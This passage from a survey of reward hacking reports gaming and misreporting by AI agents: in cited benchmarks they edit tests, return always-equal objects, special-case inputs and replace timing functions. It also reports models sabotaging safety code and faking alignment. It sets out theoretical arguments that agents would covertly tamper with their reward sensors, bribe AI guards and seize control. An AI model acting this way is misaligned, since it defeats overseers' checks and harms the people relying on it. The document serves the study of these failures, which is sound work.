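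Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two fit better. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M. The fit remained good when noise reversed a third of the labels.

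More preference data therefore helps, but very slowly. The result overstates what a developer could achieve, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find the peak. A developer without access to the true reward would not know where to stop. They also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and did not train one by reinforcement learning.

The theory does not explain why the gold score falls after the peak. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so optimising it harder never reduces true reward on average. The fall must come from how a trained reward model differs from this ideal proxy.

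### Language-model agents that cheat on tests

Gao and colleagues doubted that their models could manipulate a reward. By 2025 language models were working as agents that could edit files and run programs, often including the programs that scored them.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the score in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, but in under 1% on METR's larger set of general software tasks. This is probably because the agents could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. The true reward was METR's judgement of whether a run had done the task as intended. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) notes that one trick was to replace the function that measured time, so that the scoring program misread how fast the agent's code ran. This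 is reward tampering, because the agent changes the measurement without making the program faster.

Finding cases of reward hacking usually means reading transcripts, which is slow and depends on judgement. Zhong and colleagues avoid this with tasks that no agent can pass honestly. They change the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. In one problem, the function should count certain integers, and the correct count for the range 10 to 20 is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. In a second version of the benchmark, the tests contradict each other. The agents are told to follow the written instructions if the tests conflict with them, so the instructions are the true reward, passing the tests is the proxy, and every pass violates the instructions.

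GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, single-file exercises with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are not rates for current systems.

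The agents cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it.
- They returned an object that claims to be equal to anything it is compared with.
- They counted how often a function had been called, and gave different answers to the same question.
- They recognised the specific test input and returned whatever the test expected.

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Editing a test tampers with the scoring process, whereas recognising a test input is ordinary reward hacking, because it leaves the process intact and exploits a gap in what it checks. The benchmark counts both as cheating and does not separate them in its headline rates.

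On the short exercises, cheating depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked to implement the function and pass all tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of the tasks with contradictory tests. When told to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, it cheated in 1%. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Wording had less effect on the software problems, where GPT-5's 54% rate was measured with a similarly strict prompt and rose only to 66% with a looser one. Good instructions seem to help less when the work is long and complicated.

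Cheating fell more when Zhong and colleagues let the agents end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tests dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but did not block the other three methods of cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, partly because an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding them also made the agents worse at the original, solvable problems.

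These tasks are artificial. They measure what an agent does when it cannot pass honestly, so they provide little evidence of how often it cheats on solvable problems. Developers report similar behaviour in ordinary use, such as an assistant that deleted a failing test file without fixing the bug, but these anecdotes don't establish how common the behaviour is.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, nobody was training these models while they took the test, so passing earned them no reward. They behaved as if passing were the goal, perhaps because similar passes had been rewarded in training, or because the prompt and the repeated feedback about failed tests suggested it. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right. If it is the first, the models kept cheating after the reward that had taught them to cheat was gone, which resembles goal misgeneralisation as much as reward hacking.

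### When cheating distorts the measurement

Cheating also makes a model's capability harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating. For example, if a model completes four of ten runs honestly, passes two by cheating and fails the other four, its success rate is 60% when cheating counts as success, 40% when it counts as failure and 50% when the evaluator discards those runs. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the model is above, below or exactly at the 50% threshold. The benchmark score is a proxy for real ability, whether or not anyone trains on the score.

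Agents can also target the scoring system itself. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August 2026 investigation found that a main motive appeared to be working out how the scorer worked.

### What else a model learns from reward hacking

In the cases described so far, the harm has been bad work that scored well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined a less obvious harm in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tests, either through specially written documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments where those tricks worked. The tests were the proxy, and a proper solution to the task was the true goal.

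The model learned to cheat, as expected. In tests unrelated to passing coding exercises, it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of runs. Further training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

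The training environments had never rewarded any of this wider behaviour. The flawed reward explains the cheating, but the rest came from how the model generalised from it. When the researchers changed a single instruction in the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. They call this technique inoculation prompting. One plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules more generally, whereas cheating with permission does not.

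Wang and colleagues suggest instead that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then applies this strategy elsewhere. That would explain why cheating spreads from one test to another, but it is less clear why permission to cheat would then make such a difference.

The study shows that the wider effect can happen, but it does not show how often. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where the tricks would work. A model that had to discover the tricks itself might learn them later or in a different form.

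It is also unclear how far developers can trust the remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that a model looks safe in standard tests but misbehaves when a trigger appears. Anthropic's result with chat-style training fits that pattern, since the model behaved well only on the kind of prompt it had been trained on. To evaluate a remedy, developers would therefore need to test the model in settings like those where it learned to cheat, including long tasks where it has access to the tests.

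## Agents that plan with a Bayesian mixture of environments

In those experiments, training pushed a policy towards whatever behaviour had earned reward. An agent can instead keep a list of hypotheses about how its environment works, update their probabilities as evidence comes in, and plan with all of them at once. Theorists use this design as a model of a very capable agent because they can prove what it learns and how much reward it collects. The same proofs show where it can fail even if its reward is correct.

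### Histories, hypotheses and the mixture

Here the observation and the reward together form a percept, and the history is the full list of actions and percepts so far. An environment gives the probability of each next percept after any history and action. This setting covers much more than Markov decision processes, because it does not require situations to recur or the agent to see the full state of the world.

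Because the reward is part of the percept, the agent has no access to the rule that produces it. The agent has to predict rewards as it predicts images or sounds, and each of its hypotheses covers both how the environment responds to actions and what rewards follow.

The results below assume finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1. Every value is divided by the sum of the discount weights, so a policy that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

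The agent starts with a model class, a finite or countable list of environments, and gives each environment ν a prior weight w(ν) above zero. The Bayesian mixture ξ is the weighted average of their predictions:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

After a history h, Bayes' rule replaces each prior weight with a posterior weight:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. Suppose one hypothesis says that a tree has ripe fruit on 80% of days and another says 20%, with equal prior weights. The mixture predicts fruit with probability 0.5. After one day with fruit, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the mixture predicts fruit with probability 0.68.

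A policy's value under the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the posterior. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises this value. To find it, the agent considers each action, averages over the percepts that might follow, works out its best next action after each of them, and so on. This calculation includes what the agent would learn from those percepts, so the agent explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up by exploring.

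### AIXI

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the extreme case of this design. Its model class contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, including random ones. The prior weight of an environment is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program on some fixed universal computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is 20 bits longer has a prior weight about a million times smaller.

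By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all these environments with these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that AIXI is not necessarily the best agent in each individual environment.

No program can compute AIXI's choices. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that under AIXI's original definition, even a program that can revise its answer forever cannot always settle on the right action. One reason is that it cannot determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. If the definition of value is changed slightly and the agent only has to choose a nearly optimal action, a program can eventually settle on one, but nobody can know when its current answer has become good enough.

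AIXI is therefore an ideal to approximate. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) replaced the class of all programs with a much smaller class of prediction trees, and replaced exact planning with random sampling of possible futures. They reported encouraging results on a range of test problems.

### The prediction bound

The guarantee about prediction comes from a single inequality. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them belongs to the true environment μ. For every history, therefore,

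ξ(percepts | actions) ≥ w(μ) · μ(percepts | actions)

It follows that the logarithm of μ/ξ is never more than ln(1/w(μ)). Averaging this logarithm over the histories that μ produces gives the KL divergence between the true distribution and the mixture. Since the probability of a sequence is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, this divergence splits into a sum with one term per step:

Σ E[KL(true next percept ‖ predicted next percept)] ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

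The bound does not depend on the number of steps, so it limits the agent's total expected prediction error over its lifetime. Veness and colleagues state the bound for squared errors, which are never larger than the KL terms.

Suppose the class contains 1,024 equally weighted deterministic environments. The bound is then ln 1,024 nats, or 10 bits. Each time the mixture assigns a probability of one half or less to the percept that occurs, it uses up at least one of those bits, so this can happen at most ten times over the agent's lifetime, however long that is. For AIXI in an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is 693 nats. Errors must eventually become rare, but the bound allows some to come very late.

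The guarantee holds only if the true environment is in the model class. Otherwise, the bound is the minimum, over models in the class, of ln(1/w) plus the KL divergence of the truth from that model over the whole history, where w is the model's prior weight. If the best model's divergence grows by 0.01 nats per step, the bound rises by 10 nats every 1,000 steps and no longer guarantees that the errors go to zero.

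AIXI does not always meet the requirement that its class of environments contain the true world. The class is broad, covering every computable world, but AIXI is itself not computable, so a world that contains another AIXI lies outside it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts, and with a larger class that includes worlds containing such agents.

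### From predictions to values

A policy's value depends on the whole future, so accurate predictions of the next percept are not quite enough to estimate it. The inequality above also has a stronger consequence, which Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses to prove that for any policy π

V(π under the mixture) − V(π in the true environment) → 0

with probability 1, as long as the agent follows π. The mixture's probabilities for all possible futures approach the true ones. If the two differ by at most δ for every event, the two values also differ by at most δ, because a value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1.

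An agent that follows its Bayes-optimal policy therefore eventually estimates correctly how much reward it will receive by continuing to follow that policy, so it cannot overestimate its rewards forever.

This result does not extend to actions the agent never tries. If two environments predict the same percepts for everything the agent does, each percept multiplies both weights by the same factor. The ratio of the weights therefore keeps its prior value, even if the two environments make completely different predictions for some other action.

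### A button that may be a trap

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 0.5 at each press until the agent first presses button B. From then on, the agent receives 1 at every step in the good environment and 0 at every step in the bad one, whichever button it presses. The expected reward per step from pressing B therefore equals the agent's credence in the good environment. A Bayes-optimal agent presses B immediately if that credence is above 0.5 and never presses it if the credence is below 0.5.

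| Credence in the good environment | True environment | Choice | Value received | Best achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Good | B | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Bad | B | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | Good | A forever | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Bad | A forever | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both failures are consistent with the prediction bound. In the second row, the bad environment has a prior weight of 0.1, so the bound allows a total prediction error of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The agent incurs all of this error in one step, when it receives a 0 to which it had given a probability of 0.1. After that, it predicts its low rewards perfectly. In the third row, the agent makes no prediction errors and correctly estimates the value of its own policy from the start, but it loses half of the achievable reward because its credence never moves from 0.4.

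Irreversibility makes the agent cautious here, but discounting alone can have the same effect. Suppose the agent can return to A at any time and has a discount factor of 0.9. It loses little reward if one press of B fails, so it tries B at any credence above 1 in 11. Below that, it still never tries B and never learns whether B works. A discount factor of 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 1 in 100, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the later rewards it could gain from what it learns.

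The irreversible version also shows why nobody can prove a general regret bound. Researchers usually consider a problem learnable if total regret over m steps grows more slowly than m, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. For any policy, let q be the probability that it ever presses B if it has seen only A's payments. Its long-run loss per step is 0.5 · (1 − q) in the good environment and 0.5 · q in the bad one. At least one of these is 0.25 or more, so no policy can make the average loss go to zero in both environments. This applies to every learning method because the argument doesn't assume Bayesian planning.

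### Four meanings of "optimal"

If no agent can do well in every environment, it is unclear what would make an agent optimal. The literature offers several definitions, and the two-button example shows how they differ.

| Criterion | Requirement | Always press A | Press B at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | No policy has a higher value under the mixture | Met if credence is below 0.5 | Met if credence is above 0.5 |
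| Pareto-optimal | No policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Met | Met |
| Self-optimising | Average reward approaches the best achievable in every environment | Not met | Not met |
| Asymptotically optimal | Value approaches the best achievable from the agent's current history, in every environment | Not met | Met |

In the last entry, the agent has pressed B in the bad environment and gets nothing. It still counts as optimal from that point on because no policy could then get more.

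Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. For any policy and any rival that would beat it, there is a history after which the two choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other, so the rival does worse in that environment.

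Self-optimisation would be a stronger guarantee. If any policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy is too, but no policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, because it contains traps. In Markov decision processes where the agent can always get from any state to any other, the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal, provided that the agent plans increasingly far ahead over time. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, because it stops exploring too early.

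### Dogmatic priors

The remaining optimality criterion is Bayes-optimality, which AIXI satisfies by definition. How useful this is depends on the prior, and Leike and Hutter construct some very bad priors.

Let π be any computable policy, such as one that does nothing, and let ξ be an ordinary AIXI mixture. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. A new mixture that weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a legitimate AIXI prior for some choice of universal computer.

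While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their relative weights do not change. A deviation earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore keeps following π as long as π's expected reward under ξ is more than ε. With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that it will get no reward after any deviation, so it will keep following a policy that earns only 2% of the maximum reward.

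Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that considers only the next reward is unaffected, because it ignores threats about later rewards.

The same prior barely harms prediction. It lowers the true environment's weight by a factor of about 100, which adds 4.6 nats to the lifetime bound. The choice of universal computer hardly matters for prediction, since any such computer can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. This common argument fails for action, because a belief about untried actions can determine what the agent does without ever being tested. Genewein and colleagues mention the argument but allow that the choice may matter in practice.

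Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. The prior in effect relabels the agent's actions at random at every step and hides the new labels from it. Every sequence of actions then has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the computers behind these priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The obvious test is whether the suspect computer and a reference computer can simulate each other with short programs, but the dogmatic computer can pass it. At ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the reference computer. In the other direction, the reference computer needs a constant number of extra bits plus enough to describe π and ε, which is little if π is simple. The test also doesn't settle which computer should be the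 reference.

The agent with a credence of 0.4 is probably the more important case, because nobody chose its prior to make it fail. Mild pessimism about an untried button was enough to keep it from ever learning what the button does.

### Exploring by sampling hypotheses

Since the fault is too little exploration, the natural repair is to add more. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) do this in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, using a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for that environment. It draws again after an effective horizon, a period long enough to cover nearly all of the discount weight on future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps cover 99% of that weight.

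In the two-button example with a credence of 0.4, each draw has a 40% chance of selecting the good environment, and the agent then presses B. The chance that it has pressed only A after ten draws is 0.6%. A dogmatic prior cannot constrain such an agent forever either, because the agent will eventually draw an environment without the threat and deviate.

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment in the class, the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value goes to zero. The posterior weights eventually settle down. Any environment ρ that keeps a substantial weight will come up in the draws again and again, so the agent keeps trying out ρ's best policy. If ρ and the true environment μ disagreed about the results, the percepts would show it and the weights would still be moving. Late in the agent's life, therefore, the surviving environments nearly agree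 about each other's best policies:

V(μ's best policy in μ) ≈ V(μ's best policy in ρ) ≤ V(ρ's best policy in ρ) ≈ V(ρ's best policy in μ)

Whichever surviving environment the agent draws, the policy it then follows is close to the best one for the true environment.

The convergence is in expectation, so bad stretches may recur forever as long as they become rarer, and the theorem gives no rate. A guarantee on regret requires another assumption, which Leike and colleagues call recoverability. It means roughly that after any mistakes the agent can eventually get back to a position about as good as if it had made none. With this assumption and some minor conditions on discounting, average regret per step goes to zero.

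Without recoverability, Thompson sampling can be worse than the under-exploration it is meant to correct. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that B is a trap. A Bayes-optimal agent stays with A. The Thompson sampler presses B with probability 1% at each draw, so after 500 draws there is a 99.3% chance that it has pressed B at least once. If B is a trap, the agent almost certainly ruins itself by an action it believed to be ruinous, yet it still satisfies asymptotic optimality afterwards.

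Leike and Hutter raise the same objection to BayesExp, an earlier agent by Tor Lattimore that explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly shrinking threshold. BayesExp reaches a weaker form of asymptotic optimality, in which the gap vanishes on average over time, but to do so it must take actions it knows are very probably harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good optimality criterion would be. A designer worried about irreversible harm would presumably want an agent that explores less than AIXI, as pessimistic agents do.

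### Utility functions other than reward

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from maximising reward to maximising the expected value of a utility function that scores whole histories. The agent's percepts need not contain a reward. The extension is motivated partly by the argument that a reward-maximising AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give.

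The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility to any desired precision. Discounted reward meets this condition. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at a time of its choosing, and gets utility 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t. Pressing one step later always gives more utility, but never pressing gives zero, so no policy is optimal.

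Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to treat programs that stop producing output. AIXI's class cannot exclude them, because no algorithm can identify them all, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. The missing probability could represent either the agent's death or ignorance about what comes next.

Whether the missing probability is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance at each step that no further percept arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst continuation, the agent still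 expects a reward of 1 per step, the lowest reward any percept carries in this example. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and do not claim that ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst.

The extension gives designers more freedom in stating a goal, but they still have to state it as a function of what the agent does and perceives. A utility function computed from a camera image would assign the maximum value to the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

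The theorems about AIXI and Thompson sampling concern only the reward the agent receives, not a true reward that it may stand in for. If a Bayesian agent controlled the boat in CoastRunners, the prediction bound would ensure that it learned how its actions produce points. Asymptotic optimality would ensure that it ended up circling in the lagoon, or doing whatever scores higher, but not that it finished the race. If tampering with the reward signal produced even more reward, an agent that did so would still satisfy these guarantees.

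## When reward data cannot distinguish the goal from the reward signal

The guarantees about Bayesian agents do not settle whether such an agent would ever try to tamper with its reward signal. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents in an environment with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own observations. LessWrong's *Delusion box* explains that a reinforcement learning agent would use the device because its utility depends only on its inputs. It would replace them with whatever inputs indicate maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current to the reward centre of its brain.

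Ring and Orseau compared agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge, each with access to a box that lets it choose its own inputs. The prediction-seeking agent benefits from the box because it can feed itself inputs that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as intended, since it learns nothing from inputs it chose itself. The reward-seeking agent acts like an agent whose only task is to survive, because its reward stays at the maximum as long as its code stays intact.

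Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has somewhat less incentive to fake its inputs if it also needs them to navigate, because faking them deprives it of accurate information. But if the reward comes from a separate sensor, the agent can fake that sensor's readings and still perceive its surroundings accurately.

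The agents in these examples know what the delusion box does. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would think of such a possibility on its own and have reason to test it, even if its reward had always been correct.

### The box and the camera

Suppose that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. This assumes away all the problems of misspecification in the earlier sections. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward, and at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

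- Box hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- Camera hypothesis: the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Cohen calls the box hypothesis the distal model and the camera hypothesis the proximal model. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward equally well, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights, however much good data the agent gets from ordinary operation. An agent that maximises reward under the distal model improves the world, whereas under the proximal model it only needs to control what the camera sees.

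The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens while the box shows 0.8. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.8 and the camera hypothesis a reward of 1. The reward will be 1, because the program computes it from the image. An experiment can therefore refute the box hypothesis, which the designers want the agent to believe, but not the camera hypothesis, which they want it to reject. The agent could then test in the same way whether the reward is the number in the image or the signal in some wire behind the camera.

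The magic box is only there to simplify the argument. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a human smile. The agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera.

### What a test is worth

Testing the camera hypothesis can be worthwhile even if the agent considers it unlikely. Suppose the agent assigns it a probability of 0.01, currently gets a reward of 0.8 per step, and weights the next million steps equally. If the hypothesis is true and the agent can exploit it, the agent gains 0.2 per step, or 200,000 in total. The expected gain is 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000. If the test takes one step, the agent loses at most 0.8 in reward by running it.

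| Steps ahead | Expected gain at credence 0.01 | Lowest credence at which the test pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 in 25 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 250 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2 billion | 1 in 250 billion |

Even after a successful test, the agent could lose the reward if somebody takes the paper away. By the same arithmetic, it has reason to go to great lengths to prevent this. If it can cut the chance of losing the whole million steps from one in a million to one in ten million, its expected reward rises by 0.9, more than a full step's reward before the test. Cohen's example is an agent that builds a defence against comets. In the University of Oxford's summary, he argues that such an agent can always use more energy to make its sensors more secure, and always will, which would eventually leave none for people to grow food.

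### The assumptions and their weak points

Cohen went through the premises in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. There are six:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. Its prior does not favour the box hypothesis overwhelmingly.
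4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The agent's possible actions include some way to gain lasting control over its reward, against human resistance if necessary.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent runs the test. Concluding that this leads to disaster also requires assumptions 5 and 6. Cohen does not think all of this is inevitable. He designed the pessimistic agent described in the next section, which violates assumption 2, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy that assumption.

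**A bias towards the intended hypothesis.** Assumption 3 fails for a chess program because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis on which the program runs on a computer on planet Earth and gets reward when that computer registers a win. Under AIXI's prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight with every extra bit of description, an agent that looks a million steps ahead no longer gains from running the test once the camera hypothesis is about 18 bits longer than the box hypothesis. For an agent that looks a trillion steps ahead, the threshold is 38 bits. These differences are small, so designers could probably build in the necessary bias if they knew how to control an agent's prior.

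Cohen replies that the gap in complexity shrinks as the agent's work becomes more general. An agent that already has to model cameras, computers and the people who use them needs few extra bits to describe a reward that comes from a camera. Designers might try to widen the gap with training examples in which they hold paper in front of the lens and press a button that tells the agent to disregard the reward. But the data would also fit the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which is probably only slightly longer to describe. Cohen would like to see research on whether such examples can add enough complexity.

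A chess program can only choose among a few dozen moves, and probably none of them would test where its reward comes from. Agents that do useful work in the world have more options, and Cohen thinks a highly intelligent one would usually find a test that sacrifices little reward.

The calculation above counts only the step that the test uses up, which may be the agent's smallest loss. If people switch off an agent that they catch covering its camera, the agent loses about 800,000 in future reward. A chance of being caught above 0.25% would then outweigh the expected gain of 2,000. An agent in this position would look for a test that nobody notices or that looks like an accident. It might not need to run a test at all, because if glare makes the camera misread a 3 as an 8 just once, the agent can see which number its reward matched.

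**Short horizons.** At a credence of 0.01, the test is worthwhile only if the agent looks more than 400 steps ahead. An agent that cares only about the next 100 steps would leave the camera alone, and Cohen accepts that sufficiently short-sighted agents escape the argument. He cautions that if an agent maximises reward until a timer runs out and can interfere with the timer, designers should ask how long that interference would take, not how long it would take to seize control of anything larger. A short horizon also defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to find actions whose benefits come later.

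**Limited actions.** Assumption 5 fails if no available sequence of actions leads to lasting control. Restricting the agent to text does not by itself rule out such control, because the agent can use text to persuade people who can act in the world.

Cohen argues that using other AI systems as guards could fail because a more capable agent could offer them permanent maximum reward for staying out of its way, and they would have no reason to refuse. One of the interviewers suggested giving a guard the goal of thwarting the other agent, but Cohen thinks this would be unstable because a small advantage for either side could decide the contest. His bribery argument assumes that the guards also maximise reward over a long horizon and would tamper if they could, so it does not cover short-sighted guards or guards with a different design.

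Agents can evidently tamper well before they have the capabilities that the argument requires, and with much less at stake. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to an agent too weak to take over, because people would shut it down if it did anything that looked bad. This implies that moderately capable agents should behave well. Yet in METR's tests, o3, which is nowhere near able to take over, replaced the function that timed its code. Nobody was going to stop it during the run, so small-scale tampering carried little risk.

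### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that agents trained with reward need not want it. The training algorithm uses reward to strengthen some behaviours over others, but the resulting system need not have any notion of reward. An interviewer compared this to breeding from whichever dog in a litter does a trick best, without ever giving a dog a treat. After many generations the dogs do the trick well, but none has learned to want treats.

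This objection matters for neural networks, because nobody writes down their goals. It does not apply to the Bayesian planners of the previous section, which maximise expected reward by construction.

Cohen's main reply uses an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to learn in the first few rounds of each game what counts as success. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent can interfere with that observation whether or not we call it "reward". Cohen also finds it hard to believe that a system could become far better than any person at maximising reward without in some sense trying to. On his account, saying that a program "just wants to win at chess" means that it has an overwhelming bias towards one hypothesis about its reward. Training would have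 to produce that bias, and we can ask whether it does.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could train its policy on imagined situations like this before they occurred, and so discard policies that pursue a stand-in for reward.

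This answer probably shows that capable agents will respond to evidence about their goal while they work, but it is less convincing about how far ahead they will look. The debate about what trained agents pursue is partly about that question. Training on blocks of 50 rounds favours whatever raises the score within the block. Such an agent might well tamper with the score display, but nothing in its training would have favoured a plan to guard the display for a million years.

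Experiments so far provide little evidence about this. In the 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic researchers trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with simple flattery, and then put them in a setting where they could edit the code for their reward. The models rewrote it a small fraction of the time, although they had never trained on that task. These models are now old, and the researchers chose the tasks to lead up to tampering. Anthropic's later work on coding environments, described above, found a wider range of misbehaviour with more realistic tasks. Both studies show that a habit of exploiting rewards can carry over to new situations, but neither shows an agent weighing hypotheses about the source of its reward and running a test to decide between them.

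### Corrupted reward channels

The box and the camera are one case of a general problem that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) formalises. Every state has a true reward, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function produces from the true one. By the paper's "no free lunch" theorem, if the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

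The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If the true rewards in one are R, between 0 and 1, the true rewards in the other are 1 − R, and a different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves the same in both. Let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any policy can collect in the original over t steps, and suppose that the agent collects G. In the mirror image it collects t − G, while the best policy there collects t − m. The regrets are

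M − G in the original, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.

They add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

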